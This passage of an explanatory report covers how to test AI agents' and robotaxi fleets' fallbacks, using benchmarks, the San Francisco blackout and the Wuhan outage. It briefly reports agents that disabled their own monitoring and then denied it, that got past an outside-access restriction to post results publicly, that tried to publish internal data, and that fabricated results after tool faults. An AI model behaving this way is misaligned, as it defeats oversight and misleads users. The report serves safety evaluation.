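| notice? | Share of faulted runs in which it treats the result as a problem, compared with the share in fault-free runs |
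| stop? | Share of impossible or forbidden tasks on which it carries on (the false continue rate) |
| ask? | Share of its questions that concern missing information, and share of the missing information that it asks for |
| restore? | Share of runs that end with the records in the right state, including other people's changes |
| report truthfully? | Share of final messages that contain a false claim |

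*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) combines the share of an agent's questions that are relevant and the share of missing facts it obtains into their harmonic mean, Ask-F1. Suppose an agent lacks four facts and asks five questions, and only three are relevant, each obtaining a different missing fact. The shares are 60% and 75%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75) = 0.67. An agent that obtains all four facts but asks 40 questions, only four of them relevant, scores 0.18.

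To check whether an agent restored what it changed and reported what it did, the tester needs the tools' own records, because the agent's account may be false. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent removed a monitoring component and then told the user that it hadn't.

### A refund that times out

Suppose the refund agent asks the payment service to send a customer £80 and receives no reply. The service may have sent the money and then lost the connection, or it may never have received the request. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases, so the tester should run both.

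| What the agent does next | If the money had moved | If it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a new request | The customer receives £160 | The customer receives £80 |
| Assumes that the payment worked | The customer receives £80 | The customer receives nothing |
| Stops and reports that the outcome is unknown | The customer has £80, but a person must check | The customer waits until a person checks |
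| Looks up the refund number, and repeats the request under that number only if there is no record | The customer receives £80 | The customer receives £80 |

The last option works only if the service keeps searchable records and treats a repeated refund number as the same refund, a property engineers call idempotency.

Suppose the tester runs each version 50 times with an agent that always sends a new request and then reports "£80 refunded". If the agent acknowledges all the timeouts, it scores 100% for noticing them. But half its runs end in the wrong state with a false report, and the company has overpaid a total of £4,000.

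*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested similar safeguards in software that carries out agents' actions, using a test system of alerts, tickets and case records. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, simpler versions of the software repeated the action 117 times and the full version never did. When Xu switched off the step that looks up what happened, the software still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where it crashed just after acting, it could not determine whether the action had taken place.

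The full version of these safeguards handled about one-seventh as many actions in a given time as the simplest one. When Xu injected faults into the step that saves evidence, 75 of 100 trials ended unresolved. Xu replayed recorded model outputs, so the results apply to the software around the model and not to the model's judgement.

### Results under tool faults

Agents handle explicit errors much better than plausible wrong values. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 tasks, with at most one fault injected per run. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of fault-free trials, partly because the test environments produce errors of their own. Compared with that baseline, wrong values raised the rate by 32 percentage points and explicit errors raised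 it by 64.5.

Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than ordinary models from the same families. They changed their plans more often but recovered no more tasks. Recovery is hard to measure because agents vary so much from run to run. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a tester who compares a faulted run with a single normal run may blame the fault for ordinary variation.

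*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with nine types of fault, for 2,100 faulted runs. The agents reached the right answer in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model, and stated a false result in 6% to 26%. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Incomplete data led to a false result in 38% of runs, compared with 15% when the system denied access outright. Most agents reported that they had failed when they were denied access.

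The researchers then added a monitor, which combined a stronger model with code that checked the agent's answer against the tools' outputs. False results fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and right answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Such code is unlikely to catch the revenue error, though, because $32,000 is the correct total of the rows the agent received.

AgentCheck's 120 scenarios show a similar weakness. All five agents did worst on stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. The best agent passed 105 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's pass rate on timeouts from three in ten to ten in ten, but barely helped with stale data because the data was still stale on the second try.

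Most of the models in these studies are smaller or older than the best available in December 2026, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of the leading agents. But size alone may not make agents cope better with faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) found that average scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 under faults, and that a model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its score than one with 20 billion.

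### Impossible tasks and vague requests

In *Just Do It!?* (2025), a researcher asked an agent to find a YouTube video uploaded 46 years earlier, long before YouTube existed. The agent sorted the videos by date and kept scrolling.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built 1,036 impossible tasks by taking tasks that three models had completed and removing the tools all three had used. They told each agent to judge whether the task was feasible before starting. Even so, the false continue rate ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for the worst of nine models. Dividing the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. A test also needs to include possible tasks and count how often agents stop needlessly on them, just as *AbstentionBench* needed answerable questions.

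A vague request is harder to recognise because the agent can usually act on it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of such gaps using 48 tasks, each with a complete version and six versions in which something is unclear or missing. It reports 20,160 runs across five models and four sets of supporting software. When the goal was unclear or missing, task completion fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the restrictions were unclear or missing, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those restrictions fell by 73 points.

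The scoring is harsh, since an agent could innocently break a rule nobody had told it about. The finding still matters for deployment because users do leave such rules out. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions the agents asked would let them finish some of the incomplete work but wouldn't prevent most violations. Agents have a less obvious reason to ask about a missing restriction than about a missing goal, because they can often keep working without knowing the restriction.

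Newer models ask for clarification more often, but not always usefully. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of cases on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. Together, the models asked 609 questions across the benchmark, of which 53% were about something the user had already stated and only 24% about something the user had left out.

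### Blocking invented details

A developer can also check each tool call before it runs. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, built a critic that uses a model's internal numbers to detect, as the model writes a call, any details the user never gave. If a user asks for a flight to Sydney and the agent makes up a date, the critic blocks the booking and flags the date to the agent.

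The researchers tested the critic with a small model on 200 tasks that used unfamiliar tools. The share of correct details in the calls that went ahead rose from 52.5% to 66.8%. But the critic blocked 13.2% of correct calls, and the agent completed only about 2% of the tasks with or without the critic. On tasks like those used in training, the critic blocked only 2.9% of correct calls, and the agent's success rate rose from 16.4% to 22.1%.

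The critic made the agent safer by blocking bad calls, but it couldn't give the model the ability to work out good ones, so the agent still wasn't useful. It was also only relatively safe, since a third of the details in the calls that went ahead were still wrong. Reporting only the number of bad calls blocked would make this agent look much better than it was, so testers should report completed tasks alongside harmful actions. A more capable model might make better use of the critic's feedback.

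### Persistence past an obstacle

Agents can also fail by persisting when they should stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built for long tasks. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, the user told it to post its results only in the company's chat system, but a public project's instructions asked for results to be posted on the project's website. The model spent an hour getting past a restriction on outside access and then posted the results publicly. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It restored limited access after adding a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions.

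A routine tool error can have a similar result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which the company's coding agent tried to publish a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed. An automated check blocked the attempt. If it had succeeded, nobody could have undone the disclosure.

Users often want an agent to persist, and retrying after a brief outage is sensible. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) therefore labels each fault by whether a retry can succeed. A tester can give the agent the same task twice, once with a temporary outage and once with an explicit refusal. The agent should retry after the outage and stop after the refusal. The tester then measures the share of refusals after which the agent tries to get the forbidden result another way.

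These tests need to run for a long time. AM-Bench ended each run after five minutes and Kraishan after 15 tool calls, so neither was likely to detect behaviour that took an hour to succeed. The tester also has to judge the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable even when the outcome is not.

### How often to ask for approval

Making the agent ask before every action that changes something protects users less than it appears to, because they soon get into the habit of agreeing. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones. Only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

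The exact figures deserve some caution because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic was promoting an automated replacement for these requests. Other evidence supports the general finding. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the users had approved actions automatically. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to keep work moving rather than trust.

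Users can therefore stop more dangerous actions when an agent asks for approval less often. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a session and 20 are dangerous. If it asks about all 1,000, a user who rejects 5% of the dangerous ones stops one. If it asks only about the 50 riskiest, which include 18 of the dangerous ones, a user who rejects 17% of those 18 stops three. The other 17 dangerous actions still go ahead, so approval cannot be the main safeguard.

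Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the company's agent had overstepped, the check missed 17%, often because it treated a vague request as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

Marking actions by reversibility doesn't necessarily reduce the number of approval requests. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs, their rules would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Saving copies of files so that the agent could edit them without approval removed only one request. Asking users to approve a whole plan may work better, since Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans, although people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. A tester can check this by including the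 same dangerous step in a plan and in a series of single requests, then comparing how often users reject it.

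## Testing the fallback itself

Asking a person for approval is a fallback too, and in Anthropic's experiment it usually failed even though each request appeared before the dangerous command ran. A fallback can also do the right thing too late. To be in time, it has to meet this condition:

detection time + decision time + transition time < time until harm

Detection time runs from the start of the problem until the detector triggers. Decision time is how long the system or a person then takes to choose a response, and transition time is how long the system takes to reach the safe state.

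Suppose a delivery robot loses track of its position and will roll off the pavement into the road in 3 seconds. It detects the problem after 0.5 seconds, takes 0.2 seconds to choose to stop and brakes for 1 second, so it stops with 1.3 seconds to spare. The robot has to stop before it asks a remote operator for help, because if she needed 10 seconds to look at the camera picture and reply, it would be in the road before she answered.

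Suppose a patient at the eye clinic will lose some sight within 30 days unless treated. Flagging the photograph takes a day, a human reader grades it within another 14 days, and the treatment appointment is 10 days after that, for a total of up to 25 days. If the readers' queue grows by a week, the total could reach 32 days and treatment would come too late, even though the detector worked perfectly.

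Averages can hide such failures. If the robot's detector takes 2 seconds in one run out of 100, the robot needs 3.2 seconds in that run and leaves the pavement. Testers should time the whole sequence from fault to safe state and report the slowest runs.

### Why unused fallbacks stop working

A fallback can stay broken for years without anyone noticing because, unlike a part in daily use, it is rarely needed. A software update might change a message that the backup computer expects, a battery might lose its charge, or the only employee who knew the procedure might leave. Even a fallback that hasn't changed can become inadequate as the system grows or changes.

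Suppose a backup has a 1% chance of breaking unnoticed in any month. If nobody tests it for five years, the chance that it is broken by then is 1 − 0.99^60, or 45%. If staff test it once a year and repair what they find, it is broken about 6% of the time. With monthly tests, it is broken about 0.5% of the time.

In a fault drill, staff cause a failure on purpose and let the fallback handle it. Some software companies do this to their live services, a practice called chaos engineering. At least some drills should come without warning, because staff who expect one will be at their desks, and in a real failure they may not be.

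Drills matter because a fallback may go unused in normal operation. Some US staff at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph. By February 2026 they had never done so outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Training keeps staff in practice, but it is weaker evidence that the fallback would work at a jammed junction with a poor mobile signal.

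### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they request confirmation from a remote operator that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and was refining them to match its current scale.

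The times below come from Waymo's filing to the state regulator (2026) and the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
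| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo's hotline about a car blocking an ambulance |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call about a car blocking a fire engine, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo emphasises that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. It attributes the trouble to a spike in requests that created a backlog and delayed the replies. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself.

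The city's account is mainly about the remaining stops and the people they held up. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, that staff had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that one ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. One stalled car held up a city transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold.

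Some of the differences are easy to resolve. The figure of 1,500 must refer to stops, because only 829 cars were there, averaging 1.9 stops each. Four per cent of 1,593 is 64, which fits the count of retrievals. Waymo adds that some stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge, and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way.

Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews moved its cars, while the city recorded at least four. Waymo also describes the first hours as free of notable problems, but a car was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 pm. The city can't resolve these differences because Waymo keeps the location and length of each stop confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that at a hearing on 9 January, the company also withheld the number of stops, citing trade secrets. Waymo published the number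 three weeks later.

Both accounts can be largely true because they measure different things. A count of crossings doesn't show how long a car waited before it crossed. The city's figures are rough, and busy staff probably left out many incidents, but they do include a baseline. The city recorded 42 reported incidents that day, compared with six the previous Saturday.

In terms of the time budget, Waymo decided to suspend service about 55 minutes after the surge in requests, and clearing the streets took hours more. The ambulance got stuck within the first half-hour. At a city hearing in March, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager said the company did not cancel trips at once because its protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations. That protocol is sensible when one car has a problem, but here it left more cars on the streets.

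On 8 June 2025, during an earlier emergency, dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message. A law paper published two months before the blackout called on regulators to make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies (cited in Smart Cities Dive, 2025).

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This should prevent the same backlog, but it removes a human check in the conditions Waymo added it for. Testers therefore need to measure how well the cars handle dark junctions without it.

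A fix for blackouts may not help much in other emergencies. Waymo cars were caught in gridlock again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to watch fireworks. In a letter quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor cited reports that the manual overrides for emergency crews "did not work as designed". Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events.

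### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan, China, began receiving calls at 8:57 pm about driverless cars blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go. A traffic officer put their number at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

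In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. Customer service didn't answer his calls, and about 30 minutes passed before an automated message attributed the problem to a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. His 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars from behind, though police reported no injuries.

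The cause is still not public. Police mentioned only a suspected system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central systems than had a fault in their driving software. Carscoops (2026) repeats one unnamed source's claim that Baidu's engineers had ordered the cars to stop where they were and collect data. Zhu's explanation fits the automated message better, but the message is weak evidence. In both explanations, something outside the cars stopped a large part of the fleet at once.

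Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. Chinese regulators stopped issuing new permits and told local governments to review their robotaxi programmes, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The regulators finished an industry-wide review in late June and gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). By early August, passengers could book the cars in three outlying districts of Wuhan.

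City officials promised in April to publish what they found. In early September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) noted that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its remedies. Other operators therefore can't check whether their own cars have the same weakness. A draft national standard addresses the suspected weakness. According to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the draft requires a car to handle the situation with its onboard systems when its connection is unstable or remote help fails.

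### When failures share a cause

Stopping can be a reasonable safe state for one car but a dangerous one for a fleet. Other drivers can usually get round a single stopped car, but a hundred stopped cars can close the main roads, including the roads that ambulances and recovery crews need.

Calculations that treat failures as independent miss this danger. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck in any given hour. On average, one gets stuck per hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same hour is about one in nine million, so it should happen roughly once in 1,000 years. But cars in a fleet share software, maps, a mobile network and a control centre. A fault in any of these can stop a hundred cars within minutes. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

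A shared fault that stops many cars at once barely changes the number of stops per car, even though it could do more harm than all the other stops together. Over two years of continuous driving, the 1,000 cars would get stuck about 17,520 times for unrelated reasons, and one shared fault that stops 100 of them would add only 0.6%. An organisation that tracks stops per car should therefore also report the largest number of cars stuck at one time.

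A single event can disable both a system and its fallback. In San Francisco, the same blackout darkened the traffic signals and cut power at some of Waymo's facilities, and the resulting traffic presumably slowed the crews sent to retrieve cars. The blackout also made each blocked street more dangerous, because emergency operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day and the fire department received 58% more.

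A tester can look for shared causes by listing everything the system depends on and marking each item that the fallback depends on too. If the car's driving software and the remote operator's video feed use the same mobile network, for example, the operator can't help when that network fails. Backup equipment also helps only if it doesn't share the fault, and two computers that run the same program can fail on the same input.

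### How many operators a fleet needs

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and eight remote operators. Each car requests help once every ten hours, and an operator takes two minutes to handle each request. The cars make 100 requests an hour, which take 200 minutes of work. That keeps 200 / 60 = 3.3 operators busy on average, so eight seem plenty.

Now suppose a blackout makes each car send six requests an hour. The resulting 6,000 requests an hour take 12,000 minutes of work, enough to occupy 200 operators. Eight operators can answer only 240 requests an hour, so the backlog initially grows by 5,760 requests an hour.

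| | Normal day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per car | 1 in ten hours | 6 an hour |
| Requests from the fleet per hour | 100 | 6,000 |
| Operators needed | 3.3 | 200 |
| Requests that eight operators can answer per hour | 240 | 240 |
| Initial growth of the backlog per hour | none | 5,760 |

The backlog can't grow at that rate for long, because a waiting car doesn't make new requests. It levels off at about 960 cars. The 40 cars still moving then make 240 requests an hour, the most the operators can answer. Doubling the staff to 16 would still leave about 920 cars stuck, so hiring alone is a poor remedy. The company has to reduce the number of requests, or let a car that gets no answer move somewhere harmless by itself.

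Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026. That is one agent for every 43 cars, compared with one for every 125 in the example. If each request also took two minutes, 70 agents could answer 2,100 an hour. The 829 cars in the San Francisco blackout would have used all of that worldwide capacity if each had made two and a half requests an hour.

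Outsiders can't replace these assumptions with real figures. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven driverless-vehicle companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. To check a fleet's staffing, a regulator needs the number of requests per car in the busiest hour, how long each request takes and the number of agents on duty.

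### Handing over to a person

Drivers vary a lot in how quickly they take back control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 30 metres per second, roughly motorway speed, a car travels 780 metres in 26 seconds.

In another simulator experiment, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. A test that stops timing when the driver touches the wheel therefore underestimates how long the handover takes. Drivers may also behave differently on a real road, where a crash could hurt them.

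In San Francisco, the wait for a free remote agent mattered far more than the delay in the connection, which has been the focus of public debate. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for agents in the US and 250 for those abroad. A two-minute stop is 240 times as long as the half-second round trip to an agent abroad. The Markey report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but Waymo's agents usually give advice instead of steering, and the report found no research or federal standard on how much delay is safe for giving advice.

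Remote operators can respond quickly and still give wrong advice. The report describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. Yet every company told the senator's office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Testers should therefore give the car bad advice on purpose and count how often it follows it, since one case can't establish how often this happens.

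The person who takes over may also be unfamiliar with the system. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a stuck driverless car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may let a firefighter drive it away. Each step takes time that firefighters need for the emergency. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers by December 2025, but a test should include people without this training, since one of them may arrive first.

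### The five tests

| Test | What the tester does | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Sends artificial requests to the operators at 2, 10 and 60 times the normal rate | The rate at which replies become too slow, and what the system does while it waits |
| Loss of communications | Cuts the connection, then restores it in short bursts | Whether the system reaches its safe state alone, and where |
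| Simultaneous failure | Triggers the fallback in the whole fleet in a simulator, and in a group of cars on a closed track | Blocked lanes, blocked emergency routes and the time taken to clear them |
| Handover to an unprepared person | Gives control to a passenger, firefighter or new operator without warning | Time until the person is in effective control, and the share of wrong actions |
| Recovery to service | Restores the power or connection after many systems have stopped | Whether they all restart or ask for help at once, and how long normal service takes to return |

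The highest load in the table matches the blackout example, where requests rose from one every ten hours to six an hour. A company can run this test without stopping any real cars by replaying recorded requests to its operators during a quiet shift while a separate team handles the real ones. It should keep raising the load until the service fails, because it won't learn the operators' limit from a test they pass.

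A weak connection can be harder to handle than a dead one. If a car starts to pull over whenever the signal drops and sets off again whenever the signal returns, it may keep stopping and starting in traffic. Testers should check how long the connection has to stay good before the car relies on it again.

Testing the response to simultaneous failures requires people from outside the company. San Francisco wants the state to require tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an emergency, and on-road exercises where a city requests them, with requirements that grow with fleet size. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, suggested in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. The drills should include real calls, because a tabletop exercise could show that nobody has agreed who will move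 a stuck car but is unlikely to show that callers will spend 53 minutes on the hotline.

The recovery test matters because the restart can overload the same operators again. If 960 waiting cars all request permission to set off, eight operators need four hours to answer them. Restarting 50 cars at a time would keep each queue to about 12 minutes. Similarly, after a camera fault at the eye clinic, readers may still be working through one day's 400 photographs when the next day's referrals arrive, so the test should continue until they have cleared the backlog.

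## Estimating the risk that remains

A tester who has measured the detector and the fallback knows how often each one fails, but not how many people the system is likely to harm. She also needs to know how often inputs fall beyond the limits and how often a failure leads to harm. The four rates combine into an estimate of the residual risk:

harm rate = b × [m + (1 − m) × f] × h

Here b is the share of inputs beyond the limits, m is the share of those inputs that the detector misses, f is the share of caught inputs for which the fallback fails, and h is the share of failures that lead to harm. The factor (1 − m) appears because the fallback can fail only on inputs that trigger it.

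| Eye clinic, per year | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs beyond the limits | 2% of 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Missed by the detector | 10% of 2,000 | 200 |
| Caught, but not graded by a reader in time | 1% of 1,800 | 18 |
| Failures of either kind | 200 + 18 | 218 |
| Patients harmed | 20% of 218 | 43.6 |

The estimated risk is about 44 harms per 100,000 photographs. Missed photographs cause 40 of them, so halving the miss rate would prevent about 20 harms, while a perfect fallback would prevent fewer than four. Many missed photographs cause no harm, partly because the system sometimes grades them correctly anyway.

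The estimate of 44 harms leaves out mistakes on familiar photographs. If the system gets 5% of the 98,000 familiar photographs wrong and 1% of those errors do harm, that adds 49 harms, which is more than the first estimate. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, also uses separate estimates for misuse and for harm that a system does while working as intended. Averages from separate estimates can be added even if the causes are related, provided no harm is counted twice.

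### What the multiplication assumes

The product is exact if the tester measures each rate among the cases that actually reach that step. In practice she often has to borrow a rate from elsewhere. She may know how often unfamiliar photographs in general lead to harm, and assume that the ones the detector misses are no different. That is an independence assumption, and it can be badly wrong even when every average is right:

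| | Obvious faults | Lookalikes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs beyond the limits | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Missed by the detector | 30 (2%) | 170 (34%) | 200 (10%) |
| Share of failures that do harm | 10% | 50% | 20% on average |
| Harms from missed photographs | 3 | 85 | 88 |

Multiplying the averages gives an estimate of 40 harms from missed photographs. The true figure is 88, because the lookalikes, such as tumours that resemble diabetic damage, are harder to detect and more dangerous. Including fallback failures, the total is 91 instead of 44. Calculating the product for each kind of photograph and adding the results avoids this error.

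A shared cause can distort the fallback figure in a similar way. Suppose 400 of the year's 2,000 photographs come from one day with a faulty camera. The detector catches 360 of them, but the readers can't keep up and grade half of those too late. Together, these 180 failures, the 200 misses and the 14 ordinary fallback failures lead to about 79 harms. A drill on a quiet day would still have measured a fallback failure rate of 1%.

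Adding a second safeguard raises the same question. If one detector misses 10% of unfamiliar inputs and another misses 20%, independence implies that both miss 2%. Without evidence of independence, Srivastava allows only a range, known as the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ chance that both fail ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

For these detectors the range is 0 to 10%, so the second one might add nothing.

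Experience with software suggests taking the upper part of that range seriously. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

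Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this can happen even if the programming teams never influence each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of 800 easy cases and 46% of 200 hard ones, or 10% overall. If their misses were independent across all 1,000 cases, we would expect both to miss the same 10. But even if their misses are independent within each group, we should expect both to miss about 42 of the same cases, nearly all of them hard.

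### Allowing for a small test

The 10% miss rate has to come from somewhere. If it comes from 20 misses in 200 tests, the true rate could easily be higher. The exact binomial bound is the highest rate p at which a result this good or better would still happen 5% of the time. For k failures in n trials, p is the solution of:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k) gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate, where k is the number of misses and n is the number of tests. For 20 misses in 200 tests, the limit is 14.2%. If the true miss rate were that high, a tester would expect about 28 misses and would see 20 or fewer only 5% of the time.

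If the detector's miss rate is 14.2% instead of 10%, it misses 284 photographs and catches 1,716. The fallback fails on 17 of the photographs it catches, bringing the total to 301 failures. If 20% of those failures cause harm, there are about 60 harms per 100,000, up from 44.

The other rates come from samples too. Suppose the clinic got its 2% from the audit of 500 random photographs, in which readers found ten beyond the limits. Using the upper bound on that rate, 3.4%, raises the estimate from 60 to 102. The audit therefore adds more uncertainty than the detector test does. If the clinic audited 2,000 photographs and found 40 beyond the limits, the bound would fall to 2.6% and the estimate to about 78.

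Combining bounds lowers the confidence level. Each of these two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 10%. A clinic that wants 95% confidence in the result can use a 97.5% bound for each. The result will usually overstate the risk, since both rates are unlikely to be at their limits together, but the clinic can safely quote it as a maximum as long as the remaining two rates are sound.

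These estimates assume that the trials are sampled independently from the conditions in which the system will be used. Two hundred photographs of 20 patients contain much less information than 200 photographs of 200 patients.

### The rule of three

When a test produces no failures, the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The solution for p is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. Srivastava gives the exact counts for three common targets: 29 clean trials for a rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials, or three years of the clinic's photographs.

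Any failure raises the number:

| Failures seen | Upper bound on the rate | Trials needed to show 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 / n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 / n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.30 / n | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 1,050,000 |
| 10 | 17.0 / n | 1,700,000 |

One failure in 300,000 trials gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.6 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. The tester can run another 174,000 trials, but she should have planned for that beforehand, because checking repeatedly until the bound looks good invalidates the 95% confidence level.

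After fixing the fault that caused a failure, a cautious tester starts testing again from zero rather than discounting the failure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and that the only way to gain confidence from testing is to run the repaired program for a long time.

The product helps because it replaces one rare event with several more common ones. The clinic would have to process about 10,000 ordinary photographs to find 200 beyond the limits, but a tester can collect 200 such photographs and test them directly. This reduces the testing needed, but the estimate then depends on assumptions about how the rates combine.

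### How far a car must drive

The best-known use of this arithmetic is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from RAND, a US research organisation. Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Three divided by that rate is 275 million miles, so the cars would have to drive that far without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

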